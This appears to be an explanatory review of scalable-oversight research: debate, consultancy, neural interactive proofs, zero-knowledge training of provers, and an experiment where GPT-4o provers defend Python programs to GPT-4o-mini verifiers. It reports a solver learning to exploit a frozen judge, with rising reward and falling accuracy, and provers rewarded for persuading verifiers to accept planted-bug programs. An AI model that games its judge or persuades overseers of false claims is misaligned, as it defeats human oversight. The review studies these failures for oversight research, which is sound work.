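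The imbalance is greater in a Merlin–Arthur classifier. Merlin can prove a program faulty by sending the faulty line, but he can't prove a program correct with any single line. Arthur's safest reply to any line that looks correct is therefore "not sure".

Other tasks favour the prover arguing "yes". If the question is whether a formula has a solution, whether two graphs are isomorphic, or whether a long document ever mentions a certain person, that prover needs only one example, while the prover arguing "no" has to rule out every possibility. Asking whether a player can force a win in a board game favours neither prover, because each would have to show a reply to every move by the opposing player. A short calculation also favours neither, because both provers can redo it. The advantage goes to the prover whose answer has a short demonstration, so a debate that works well for finding bugs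 may not work as well for approving code.

### Debate against a single advocate

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single prover, the consultant, argues for an answer and the judge (the usual name for the verifier in this literature) may question the consultant. The experimenter normally assigns the consultant's answer at random, so the consultant argues for the wrong one half the time.

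In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate on reading-comprehension questions from the QuALITY dataset, where the debaters could read the passage but the judge could not. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and optimising the debaters for persuasiveness raised accuracy further. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage weakens once the judge can read the passage, which suggests that part of the gain comes from fetching evidence rather than checking arguments.

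In a separate 2024 study, Zachary Kenton and others tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, where the debaters were more capable than the judge rather than better informed. According to Hammond and Adam-Day, debate again beat consultancy but did little better than a judge working alone, perhaps because nobody had trained the models to debate. Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained models to debate that year, by self-play on QuALITY with a variant of direct preference optimisation, which fine-tunes a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. The training raised the judge's accuracy in debate but not in consultancy, and the debaters quoted the passage more.

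All three results rely on a comparison that favors debate. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) object that a judge who hears both sides will naturally do better than one who hears only the wrong side half the time. In their test on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, debate did best at rewarding truthful agents over untruthful ones, but consultancy did worse than a judge working alone. The way the consultant's side is assigned can, by itself, greatly change the result. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to defend, it picked the right one over 90 percent of the time. A judge that believes everything it hears would therefore score over 90 percent with that consultant and 50 percent with a randomly assigned one, while providing no oversight in either case.

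In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o and the small model Qwen-2.5-7B judged claims about Covid and the climate. Both lost a lot of accuracy when a consultant argued for the wrong side. Accuracy dropped less with debate, although GPT-4o's verdicts also depended on which debater spoke first.

Elasky and colleagues removed the unfair assignment by having the prover in consultancy defend its own answer, so debate adds only the critic. They used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and the judge could see the whole problem. The table gives debate's gain in macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) for correct and incorrect answers. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself.

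| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
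| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and a simpler prompt halved the gain in the first row to 7.3 points. Rebuttals made almost no difference. The judge gave the same verdict after a single critique as after a full debate in 94 to 99 percent of cases. On these tasks, the benefit came from an independent check rather than from the exchange of arguments that the theory relies on.

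In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human and model judges on little-known scientific topics, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. They recruited people so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy left it at about 50 percent. These percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people. With groups that size, the 9-point difference between the final scores could easily be due to chance. The debate group also started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve.

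The model judges' accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent for GPT-5.2 and fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall was not statistically significant. These judges could already answer most of the questions. When a prompt randomly assigned them a true or false belief, their accuracy started near 50 percent. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy to 60.1 percent and GPT-4o's to 60.9 percent but did not improve Claude Sonnet 4's. The paper's title is therefore too sweeping. A model that keeps a false belief after a debate may also just be following its prompt.

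The effect of training may matter more than these one-off verdicts. Kenton and colleagues compared debate with what amounts to the one-message protocol, in which a solver sends a solution and a frozen judge scores it. Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, its best accuracy was 74.7 percent instead of 72.6, and it stayed near that level for much longer. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent. The slower decline is worth more than the two-point gain, because someone training on a task without known answers couldn't tell when to stop. The experiment has no consultancy condition, so it doesn't show whether a prover under questioning would have exploited the judge as quickly.

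### The case for avoiding debate

Chen and colleagues argue that debate requires too much: the two models must have equal abilities and the right incentives, and one must be truthful. They propose returning to a single prover. The main obstacle is human judgement.

Debate and single-prover questioning can both verify any problem in PSPACE, but for different reasons. Shamir's proof for a single prover turns the whole computation into polynomials, which requires an exact definition of every step. A step that relies on a person's judgement, such as whether a clause in a contract is fair, has no such definition. Debate still works, because the opponent can narrow the dispute to one step and the verifier can ask a person about that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under suitable assumptions, debate can check any polynomial-time computation with a constant number of human judgements.

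No single-prover proof can do this for every computation. Suppose the answer depends on whether an even or odd number of 10,000 human judgements are "yes". One false judgement changes the answer, so the verifier would have to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the problem in one of two ways.

A protocol can rely on the computation being robust, meaning that its output stays the same if up to a fraction $\epsilon$ of the judgements change. With 10,000 judgements and $\epsilon$ at 1 percent, a prover has to falsify more than 100 of them to change the output. The verifier can ask the prover for its list of judgements and check a random sample against a person's view. About 460 checks catch such a prover with 99 percent probability, and the number would be the same for a million judgements. The rest of the protocol proves, without further human input, that the output follows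 from the list and that the prover asked the right questions.

Alternatively, they assume that the source of the judgements behaves like a low-degree polynomial, in which case a single query is enough. A standard method extends any database to such a polynomial, but someone has to supply its value at an arbitrary point, which for an ordinary database requires reading every entry. Nobody has such a polynomial for human judgement.

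The table shows the bounds, up to logarithmic factors, for protocols in which later questions may depend on earlier judgements. The claim has length $n$, and the computation has depth $D$ and uses $\ell$ judgements in $d$ successive levels. A larger $\sigma$ means a smaller soundness error. The prover needs polynomial time in every case.

| Assumption | Cheating provers it withstands | Verifier's time | Judgements checked | Rounds |
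|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust computation | all | $\sigma d(\epsilon \ell D + 1/\epsilon + n)$ | $\sigma d/\epsilon$ | $dD$ |
| Robust computation | polynomial-time | $1/\epsilon + n$ | $1/\epsilon$ | constant |
| Low-degree polynomial | polynomial-time | $n$ | 1 | constant |

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption because people make mistakes, so a result that depends on a few of their answers means little. Defenders of debate can reply that many safety questions do depend on a few answers. One of the paper's own examples is a long contract in which every passage must be correct. If one passage in 1,000 is wrong, a single false judgement is enough to approve the contract, and 460 random checks would miss that passage 54 percent of the time. The paper suggests redundancy, but asking eleven people about each passage doesn't solve this. Even if all eleven agreed, six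 false judgements out of 11,000 would flip the verdict on that passage, and finding one of the six would take thousands of checks, more than it takes to read the contract once. The same problem arises with programs, since one bad line can make them fail.

An able opponent would point to the bad passage, and the verifier would need one human judgement to confirm it. But the opponent has to find the fault and have a reason to report it, and two copies of one model may overlook the same passage. The protocol in the first row of the table needs no opponent, and its guarantee holds against every prover. It is the better choice when the result would be wrong only if many judgements were wrong, as in a survey of thousands of documents where the conclusion rests on a clear majority.

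## Training the prover to reveal only the answer

An honest prover can reveal much more than whether a claim is true. In the graph task, a verifier that asked for the counterpart of every point would learn the complete renumbering and could pass it on. A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns only that the claim is true. Hammond and Adam-Day added this requirement to the single-prover questioning protocol by training the prover alongside two more networks, one trained to extract information from it and one trained to imitate the result. They call this variant zk-nip.

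### Proving a match without giving it away

*Understanding Smart Contracts* (2021) explains that in a zero-knowledge protocol, the verifier could have computed alone whatever it can compute by talking to the prover. The formal definition uses a simulator, a weak agent that tries to produce the transcript of the exchange without talking to the prover. If its transcripts look just like real ones, the verifier could have written everything in the real ones itself.

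In the classical example, from Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, the prover knows a renumbering that turns one graph into another. It must prove that the two graphs are isomorphic without revealing the renumbering. One round goes as follows.

1. The prover renumbers the first graph at random and sends the result, which is a third graph.
2. The verifier tosses a coin to pick one of the two original graphs and tells the prover which one it picked.
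3. The prover sends a renumbering that turns this graph into the third one.
4. The verifier checks the renumbering line by line.

The prover can answer either request if the two graphs are isomorphic. Otherwise, the third graph matches at most one of them, so any prover fails at least half the time, and repeated rounds expose it. The verifier could work out the secret by combining both answers, but it gets only one for each third graph, and one answer alone is a random shuffle.

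A simulator can produce the same transcripts because it doesn't have to work in order. It guesses which graph the verifier will pick and makes the third graph by shuffling that one. It then runs the verifier on the third graph to see which graph it picks. If the guess was right, the simulator already has the answer; otherwise it discards the attempt and starts again. The third graph looks the same whichever original it came from, so the guess is right half the time and the simulator needs two attempts on average. A cheating prover can't do this with a real verifier because it can't take back a graph it has already sent.

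The definition requires a simulator for every verifier, including dishonest ones. *Experimental asymmetric relativistic zero-knowledge proofs with unconditional security* (2025) explains that the simulator may depend on the verifier it imitates. The protocol for proving that two graphs differ shows why dishonest verifiers matter. An honest verifier learns nothing from the prover's reply, because it already knows which graph it shuffled. But a dishonest verifier might have a third graph that it knows matches one of the two, without knowing which. If it sends that graph instead of a shuffled copy, the prover's reply will reveal which one it matches.

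### Measuring the leak

For a given claim, let $P(m)$ be the probability that the real exchange produces transcript $m$, and $Q(m)$ the probability that the simulator does. The distance between them is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_m \left|P(m) - Q(m)\right|.$$

Suppose there are only two possible transcripts. The real exchange produces them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the simulator with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The distance is $\frac{1}{2}(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3$. If a transcript is equally likely to be real or simulated, someone who sees it can guess which it is with at most 65 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent by chance.

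A proof system is $\epsilon_k$-statistically zero-knowledge if, for every verifier, some simulator keeps this distance at or below $\epsilon_k$ on every true claim. Perfect zero knowledge means a distance of 0. Computational zero knowledge allows the distributions to differ, as long as no efficient test can tell them apart.

Leaks can add up when the verifier repeats the protocol. Over 230 runs, as in the earlier example, the total distance is guaranteed to stay below 0.1 only if each run leaks no more than about 0.0004.

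The computational version covers many more problems than the others. Lecture slides from MIT illustrate it with colouring a graph's points in three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. In each round, the prover shuffles the colours and locks each point's colour in a separate digital box. The verifier picks a line, the prover opens the two boxes at its ends, and the verifier checks that the colours differ. The verifier sees only two different random colours. An efficient verifier can't see into the other boxes, but one with unlimited computing power might. Every problem in NP can be translated into this one.

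According to *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021), perfect zero knowledge with a single prover can't cover all of NP unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely. The same obstacle applies to statistical zero knowledge when the permitted distance is tiny. Hammond and Adam-Day define leakage by statistical distance but assign zk-nip to PSPACE, which contains NP, so that entry fits computational zero knowledge better than their own definition. Two provers that can't communicate avoid the obstacle, so the NEXP entry for the two-prover variant, zk-mnip, is easier to defend.

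### Four agents and their losses

In zk-nip, the extractor takes the place of the deciding verifier and can ask the prover any question. The simulator imitates the resulting transcripts. Let $D$ be the largest distance, over all claims, between the real and simulated transcripts.

| Agent | What it is trained to do | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding verifier | reach the right verdict | same as in the questioning protocol |
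| Extractor | draw out replies that the simulator can't imitate | $-D$ |
| Simulator | imitate the extractor's exchange with the prover | $D$ |
| Prover | convince the deciding verifier and leak little | loss from the questioning protocol, plus $D$ |

The prover, extractor and simulator all receive both the claim and the right answer. Without the answer, the simulator would have to solve the problem itself, and the verdict would count as a leak. The requirement is slightly stricter than the classical one because $D$ also covers false claims.

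Adding $D$ to the prover's loss works against the strategy the networks learned in the graph task. Suppose two isomorphic graphs each consist of a triangle, a ring of four points and a loose point, and the extractor queries the prover for the counterpart of a corner of the triangle. All the points except the loose one have two neighbours, so a simulator that sees only their colours can't distinguish them and names each of the seven with probability 1/7. If the prover always names the same corner, the distance is 6/7. Any of the three corners is a correct counterpart, so the prover can lower the distance to 4/7 by choosing among them at random. To lower it further, the prover would also have to name points in the ring, and these wrong answers would make a true claim look false.

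The classical protocol avoids this trade-off because the prover sends a freshly shuffled graph before it receives the request. Messages in the graph task only name points, so a prover would need many messages to describe a whole graph.

The simulator would also struggle with the classical protocol. The classical simulator stores how it made the third graph, but in Hammond and Adam-Day's games, an agent chooses each message based on the claim and the messages it has already seen. A simulator limited to these would have to work out the renumbering from the graphs, and it may be too weak for that. If so, it would fail to imitate a prover that reveals nothing, and the loss would penalize the prover for a leak that isn't there.

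### Why validity must come first

A prover that sends the same message for every claim leaks nothing, because it is easy to imitate, but it also proves nothing. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore rank the prover's two aims. The prover first minimises its loss from the questioning protocol, then picks the strategy that leaks least among those that achieve this minimum. They say that a simple change to standard reinforcement-learning algorithms is enough to handle such ranked aims.

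A weighted sum doesn't give the same protection. Suppose an informative prover has an error of 0.05 on both the hardest true claim and the hardest false one, so its loss in the questioning protocol is 0, and its leakage is 0.6. If it sends a constant message instead, the verifier accepts every claim with probability 0.1. The error is then 0.9 on true claims and 0.1 on false ones, so the loss is 0.8, with no leakage. If the leakage coefficient is above about 1.3, the prover does better by sending the constant message.

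Theorem 12 concerns the ranked version. If a problem has a valid proof system that leaks at most $\epsilon_k$, then every approximate equilibrium of zk-nip, with the deciding verifier committing first and the prover second, is also a valid system that leaks at most $\epsilon_k$. Unlike in the theorem for the questioning protocol, the converse does not hold. A valid zero-knowledge system need not be an equilibrium, for instance because it leaks on false claims, which the classical definition ignores. The proof requires the extractor and simulator to play perfectly against each other.

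A system counts as valid whenever its two errors sum to less than 1, so ranking validity first still allows a prover that rarely gives its argument. Suppose a prover's full argument gets true claims accepted with probability 0.95 and leaks 0.006, and no prover can get a false claim accepted with probability above 0.05. If the prover gives this argument in only one run out of a hundred, and otherwise sends a fixed message that the verifier accepts with probability 0.05, the leakage per run falls to 0.00006. The system is still valid because the errors sum to 0.991.

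The reduction in leakage disappears when runs are repeated to make the systems equally accurate. In the original system, a majority vote over 3 runs brings each error below 1 percent, with a total leakage of at most 0.018. The almost silent system needs about 14,000 runs, and its leaks can add up to about 0.8. This is a very weak guarantee, since leakage is measured as a distance that cannot exceed 1. Leakage figures are therefore comparable only between equally accurate systems.

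### The leakage experiment

Hammond and Adam-Day tested zk-nip on the graph task. They varied the coefficient of the leakage term in the prover's loss and measured how much the probabilities of message sequences differed between the real exchange and the simulator. The average difference tended to be smaller when the coefficient was larger, which they describe as a "roughly negative correlation". They think this suggests that training settles on an equilibrium with less leakage.

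The paper does not report the verifier's accuracy at each coefficient. Those figures matter because the experiment's weighted term can reward a prover for becoming uninformative. The same downward trend would appear whether the prover learned to hide the renumbering while still convincing the verifier or simply stopped helping.

The measured quantity is an average difference in probability, which can also be tiny when the distance in the definition is large. Suppose the real exchange produces one of 1,000 transcripts with equal probability, and the simulator does the same with 1,000 different transcripts. The distance is 1, the largest possible, but each transcript's probability differs by only 0.001 between the two. A prover could therefore lower the measured difference just by varying its answers more.

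Averaging can also hide a serious leak on a rare input. If the prover revealed the whole renumbering for one pair of graphs in a thousand and nothing for the rest, the average leak would be close to zero, but the definition is based on the worst pair.

Finally, the definition covers every possible extractor, whereas the experiment trained one alongside the prover. Measured leakage can be too low if the extractor is badly trained, or too high if the simulator is badly trained and fails to imitate transcripts that a better one could. The measurement is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true leakage. A more convincing test would freeze the prover, train several new extractors against it, each with its own simulator, and report the worst leakage found together with the verifier's accuracy.

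Hammond and Adam-Day report no test of zero knowledge with language models. Measuring it would be difficult because the sum in the definition covers every possible transcript, and a single message in their code task can be 150 words long. Sampling could give an estimate if the probabilities from both models were available, but the distance would also include differences in style. If a small model wrote less fluently than the prover it was imitating, the distance could be close to 1 even if the verifier learned nothing useful from the prover's messages.

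Neural Interactive Proofs includes the two-prover variant, zk-mnip, in its comparison of protocols but has no theorem or experiment specific to it. This variant is more promising in theory than the single-prover one, because two isolated provers can achieve perfect zero knowledge. But it would require training five networks at once, and the two-prover protocol without zero knowledge already failed on the graph task with three.

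### What the secrecy would be for

Hammond and Adam-Day suggest two uses for this training. It could stop outsiders from copying a model by querying it. It could also help in a future where many AI systems question one another to get tasks done, since their owners may not want these exchanges to pass on private information or give the questioner new and possibly dangerous abilities.

Zero knowledge only partly protects against copying, because the answers remain visible. Someone who asks about 10,000 programs gets 10,000 correct verdicts, which they could use to train a rival checker. The protocol would hide the reasoning, which a copier could also learn from. The case for using it to limit the spread of abilities is stronger, as long as the yes-or-no answers are harmless. A verifier could then confirm that a stronger system had solved a dangerous problem without learning how.

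The same property is often a drawback for the oversight of code. If a prover convinced a user that a program had a bug but revealed nothing else, the user would know to reject the program but not which line to fix. Explanations help a weak checker understand a program by giving it information it could not have worked out itself. The leakage term penalises this, so a designer has to decide whether the prover should also teach the verifier or only convince it. Hammond and Adam-Day note that zero knowledge suggests a fundamental limit on how much an agent might learn from a more powerful one.

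When a claim can be stated exactly, conventional cryptography is a better way to keep information secret. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lets a company prove that it ran a particular language model without revealing the model's parameters, so customers can tell whether the company has substituted a cheaper model. The proof doesn't show that the model's output is correct. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) applies such methods to exchanges between agents. It combines simple statements into compound ones and can prove, for example, that at least one of two statements is true without revealing which. People designed the messages in both systems, so secrecy doesn't depend on how well an extractor was trained. But neither system provides a way to prove that a program satisfies a loosely worded request.

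### Between a person and a language model

In *Human-LLM Deliberation as an Interactive Zero-knowledge Proof Protocol*, Zhang and Sedoc (2025) replaced the trained verifier with a person who challenges a language model's claims. They claim that this protocol is an interactive proof and can be extended to zero knowledge. In the follow-up with Dean Foster, Zhang and colleagues explain that the 2025 guarantees assume an idealised verifier and independent rounds. They drop both assumptions for their new soundness and completeness results, and make a narrower claim about privacy.

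Here the secret is the model's private state, such as its weights or the documents it has retrieved. The person checks the claim repeatedly and accepts it once there is enough evidence. The timing of the person's decision could reveal something about that state. For example, if the model answers less reliably when certain documents are missing, an early rejection suggests that it hasn't retrieved them.

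Zhang and colleagues prove that stopping an exchange early leaks nothing if the full exchange leaks nothing. If a simulator can imitate the full exchange, applying the same stopping rule to its output gives an imitation of the shortened one. Any efficient test that could distinguish the shortened exchange from its imitation could also distinguish the full exchange from its imitation, by first applying the stopping rule to both.

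The result covers only true claims, an honest model and a person who follows the prescribed procedure, and it provides only computational zero knowledge. Most importantly, it assumes a simulator for the full exchange, which Zhang and colleagues do not construct for conversations with a language model. Such a simulator would have to reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers, because the pattern of mistakes may depend on the private state.

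In the two worked examples, a conference schedule and a matrix product, the simulator exists trivially because the person already has the schedule and the records, or the matrices, and could compute every correct answer alone. An honest model that never errs therefore has nothing to reveal. Privacy would matter if the model had read a confidential medical file and claimed that the patient qualified for a treatment. A person who followed the procedure might learn only whether the patient qualifies, but the guarantee would not cover someone who departed from it by asking about the diagnosis.

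## The code-checking experiment with language models

In their second experiment, Hammond and Adam-Day tested learned verifiers on a task without a formal specification. The verifier reads a programming problem in English and a Python program, and decides whether the program solves the problem. They trained one verifier to do this alone as a baseline, and compared it with verifiers trained under the five protocols that don't require zero knowledge.

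### Correct programs and planted bugs

The problems come from APPS (the Automated Programming Progress Standard), a collection of 10,000 programming exercises with about 232,000 human-written solutions and 132,000 test cases. The exercise descriptions average 293 words, and the difficulty levels are introductory, interview and competition.

Hammond and Adam-Day made faulty programs by having GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, alter correct ones. They asked it for an error that was as hard to spot as possible and made the program fail on a small fraction of inputs. They also told it not to change the formatting or variable names. They kept an altered program only if it was still valid Python and failed at least one test case. Otherwise they tried again with another human solution to the same problem. They also removed all comments. The resulting dataset had 4,877 problems, each with one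 correct and one faulty program. They used 90 percent of it for training and the rest, about 975 programs, for testing.

The median bug changes seven characters, but the example printed in the paper changes only one. The correct program numbers the points of a network along each path as 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 and reports every point numbered 3. The faulty version counts to 4 before starting again. On a single chain of five points, both versions report only the third, so checking the program by hand on a short example like this would not reveal the bug. On a chain of six, the correct version reports the third and sixth points, while the faulty one still reports only the third.

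Planting bugs makes it certain which programs are faulty, but GPT-4o-mini wrote all the bugs. A trained verifier might therefore learn to recognize this model's typical alterations, which would not help it find mistakes made by people or stronger models. Testing the trained verifiers on wrong solutions written by people would show how much they rely on those patterns.

### What each agent is told

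GPT-4o played the provers and GPT-4o-mini the verifiers. Both are models of 2024. No message could be longer than 150 words.

In the single-prover questioning protocol (nip), the verifier's instructions state that the program has a 50 percent chance of containing a subtle bug, and that an expert will argue for acceptance whether or not the program is correct. The verifier asks one question per round, up to a limit. It must then give its decision without writing out any reasoning first, so its questions are the only other text it produces.

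The prover is instructed to play the expert and to keep arguing for acceptance no matter what. According to its instructions, only this will make the verifier robust, and the prover will be rewarded if the verifier accepts. The prover isn't told whether the program is correct. In the theory, a prover can always work out the right answer, but GPT-4o may well overlook a bug of a few characters and then defend the faulty program just as it would a correct one.

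### How a one-sided prover can still help

Such a prover always recommends acceptance, so its recommendation gives the verifier no information, but how well it defends the program can still be informative.

Suppose half of the programs are faulty, and the prover gives a precise, convincing answer to a question for 80 percent of correct programs but only 50 percent of faulty ones, because a precise answer would expose the bug in the other faulty programs. After a vague answer, the chance of a bug is 71 percent. A verifier that accepts after a precise answer and rejects after a vague one is right 65 percent of the time. If it asks five independent questions and accepts when at least four answers are precise, it is right about 77 percent of the time.

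Training works against this signal because the prover earns a reward whenever the verifier accepts, which encourages it to sound just as precise about faulty programs. If it learned to do this perfectly, the verifier could no longer use the quality of its answers to judge a program. The verifier would have to rely on answers it could check against the program, such as a statement about what a certain line does. GPT-4o-mini might be able to check such a statement even when it can't judge the whole program.

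### Two exchanges

One of the paper's nip transcripts, from before training, shows that a weak defence can also mislead. The program has to count the "nice" swaps of two numbers in the ordered list from 1 to $n$. A swap is nice if the new list can be cut into two parts with equal sums.

The verifier first asked how the program recognises a nice swap. It then asked what happens when $n(n+1)$ is not divisible by 4. The prover correctly answered that the program returns 0, because the total can't be split into two equal whole numbers. When the verifier asked about a quantity $x$, the prover gave its formula, which yields the largest number of terms, starting from 1, whose sum is at most half the total. The verifier's last question was what the program does when that sum is less than half. The prover replied that the program returns $n-x$, which it described as a "rough estimation" of the number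 of positions worth considering. The verifier rejected the program.

The count $n-x$ is correct in this case, though the prover defends it so weakly that it sounds like a guess. With $n=4$, the total is 10 and each part must sum to 5. Since $1+2=3$ and $1+2+3=6$, $x$ is 2, so the program returns $n-x=2$. Exactly two swaps work: exchanging 1 and 3 gives 3, 2 and 1, 4, and exchanging 2 and 4 gives 1, 4 and 3, 2. The transcript doesn't include the program or the correct verdict, so there may have been a bug elsewhere, but this answer isn't evidence of one. A weak defence is evidence of a bug only if the prover understands the program well enough to defend it when it is correct.

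The other nip transcript, from after training, concerns a program that looks for the stretch of a list with the largest product. The verifier asked about ties, negative numbers, the starting value of the running product, and lists with a single element. The prover's answers were about half as long as in the earlier transcript, and each ended with an assurance that the program gets this right. The verifier accepted. None of its four questions was based on anything the prover had said, so it could have written them all before the exchange began. In the earlier transcript, by contrast, the verifier's later questions were about quantities the prover had mentioned.

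Hammond and Adam-Day had GPT-4o-mini read the transcripts from each stage of training to look for trends, which two transcripts about different programs can't show. It judged whether the provers kept to their roles, whether the agents followed up on earlier points, and whether the provers quoted the problem description and did so accurately. These judgements need some caution because the same small model acts as the verifier.

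### Eight rounds of expert iteration

The models learned by expert iteration, which fine-tunes each agent on its own successes. Each of the eight rounds had three steps.

1. The agents ran the protocol on a tenth of the dataset.
2. The verifier's successes were the rollouts in which it gave the right verdict, and a nip prover's were those in which the verifier accepted.
3. Hammond and Adam-Day added these rollouts to the ones from earlier rounds and fine-tuned the original GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the whole collection.

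They started from the original models in each round, following Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues, who trained language models under the one-message protocol in 2024. This way, a round that goes badly affects later models only through the rollouts it adds. But old rollouts then make up most of the data. If every round contributes equally, seven eighths of the verifier's final training examples come from exchanges with earlier provers, including the untrained one, so the verifier gets comparatively little practice against the most persuasive prover.

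Expert iteration also never trains a model on its mistakes. If the verifier misjudges a certain kind of program every time, no example of that kind enters its training data. Such programs would matter most under the worst-case loss used in the theory.

### Why some verifiers drift towards rejection

GPT-4o-mini, the verifier, tended to reject programs even before training. In a one-message transcript from that stage, the task is to write a program that outputs a password of $n$ characters, with exactly $k$ different letters and no letter twice in a row. According to the prover, the program repeats the first $k$ letters of the alphabet until the password is long enough, giving "abcabc" for $n=6$ and $k=3$. If that description is accurate, the program is correct for every $k$ from 2 to 26, but the verifier rejected it. Hammond and Adam-Day report that the solo verifier still tended to reject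 programs after extensive changes to its prompt.

"Neural Interactive Proofs" reports that expert iteration made this tendency to reject programs worse for the solo verifier and for debate, because it keeps only the rollouts that end in a correct verdict. Suppose a verifier sees 1,000 programs, half of them correct, and accepts 30 percent of the correct ones and 10 percent of the faulty ones. It correctly accepts 150 programs and correctly rejects 450, so the fine-tuning data contains three rejections for every acceptance. The data leaves out the 350 correct programs it wrongly rejected, which could have taught it to accept more often.

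The filter alone doesn't lower the acceptance rate, however. A verifier that copied these proportions would accept 25 percent of programs, slightly more than the 20 percent it accepted before. But nothing moves the rate back towards one half. For programs that the verifier can't tell apart, the filter leaves any acceptance rate unchanged. If half of these programs are correct and the verifier accepts 20 percent of them at random, then 20 percent of its right verdicts are acceptances, and the next model learns the same rate.

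Any exaggeration then grows with each round. Suppose the verifier starts by accepting one of these programs for every four it rejects, and each round of training squares these odds because the model favours the more common answer when it is unsure. The acceptance rate falls from 20 percent to 6 percent after one round and 0.4 percent after two. Keeping the older rollouts slows the fall but doesn't reverse it. Hammond and Adam-Day don't go into this much detail, but a process like this would explain why their solo verifier ended up right every time on some programs and wrong every time on others. If it always rejects programs of a certain kind, it is right about all the faulty ones and wrong about the rest.

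Debate did worse than nip and two-prover cross-examination (mnip). Hammond and Adam-Day's leading hypothesis is that questioning a prover that only argues for acceptance counteracts the verifier's initial reluctance to accept. Debate adds a prover that argues for rejection, which they suggest is the easier job because one flaw is enough.

Two of the paper's transcripts illustrate the problem. In one from before training, the task is to print $N$ different numbers so that the medians of all stretches of the list have a mean between $N-1$ and $N+1$. The program prints $N$, $N+1$, $N-1$, $N+2$ and so on. The accuser objected that the program never calculates a median, and gave the list 4, 5, 3, 6 for $N=4$ as an example of a possible failure. It listed the medians of all ten stretches but never worked out their mean, which is 4.4, well within the allowed range. The accuser's example therefore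 supported the program. The verifier could have found this by averaging the ten medians, but it rejected the program.

After training, the verifier rejected a program that counts sets of questions, this time for a better reason. The accuser objected that the program counts only the sets that appear exactly once. When the verifier asked the defender about possible failures, the defender raised the same problem. This admission is stronger evidence than the accusation because the defender loses by making it.

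### Replacing wrong verdicts with right ones

To stop the drift, Hammond and Adam-Day switched the verifier's training to a method they called "stabilised" expert iteration. In each round they split the rollouts into two parts. In the first part they kept only the rollouts with a correct verdict, as before. In the second they kept every rollout but replaced the verifier's verdict with the true label. The second part made up 80 percent of the rollouts at the start of training and shrank steadily to zero. They trained the provers as before.

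In the example with 1,000 programs, the verifier now learns from 800 rollouts with true labels, half of them acceptances. The other 200 contribute 30 acceptances and 90 rejections. Acceptances make up 47 percent of the fine-tuning data, compared with 25 percent under the ordinary scheme.

The true labels still matter at the end of training, although the last round adds none. If the share of replaced verdicts falls evenly over eight rounds, it averages 40 percent. If the verifier is also right in 70 percent of the other rollouts, about half of the examples in the final collection have a replaced verdict. The scheme uses no more information than ordinary expert iteration, which already needs the true labels to decide which verdicts were right.

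Replacing the verifier's verdict with the true label can reinforce bad questions. Suppose a verifier asks four useless questions about a faulty program and accepts it. The stabilised scheme changes the verdict to "reject" and adds the rollout to the training data, useless questions included. If the fine-tuning covers the whole conversation, the verifier learns to ask such questions again. The true label trains it to judge programs, but nothing in these rollouts rewards it for asking good questions. A solo verifier asks no questions, so it avoids this problem. A possible compromise is to train on questions only from rollouts in which the verifier reached the right verdict itself, and to use the replaced verdicts only to train the final decision.

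### Results under ordinary expert iteration

Every protocol made the verifier modestly more accurate on the test set than the solo verifier. The gains were largest for nip and mnip, at "around 11%". Hammond and Adam-Day don't specify whether this is a gain in percentage points or a relative gain. If the solo verifier's accuracy were 60 percent, for example, the first would raise it to 71 percent and the second to about 67 percent.

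The number of training runs behind the comparison is also not entirely clear. According to the paper's experiments section, all error bars show one standard deviation across 10 random seeds. The appendix repeats the number 10 for the graph task but gives no number for the code task. Ten seeds would have required 160 fine-tuning jobs for nip alone, since each of the eight rounds trains both a prover and a verifier.

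The gains came from the nip and mnip verifiers, which had a lower false negative rate (the share of correct programs rejected) than the others and a high true positive rate (the share accepted). The solo and debate verifiers had high precision compared with their recall. The programs they accepted were usually correct, but they also rejected many correct programs.

For oversight, the share of faulty programs that the verifier accepts matters more than its accuracy. That share can rise while accuracy improves, so a gain in accuracy does not by itself mean a gain in soundness. The verifier in the earlier invented example accepts 30 percent of correct programs and 10 percent of faulty ones, so its accuracy is 60 percent. Suppose another verifier accepts 80 percent of correct programs and 40 percent of faulty ones. Its accuracy is 70 percent, but it accepts four times as many faulty programs.

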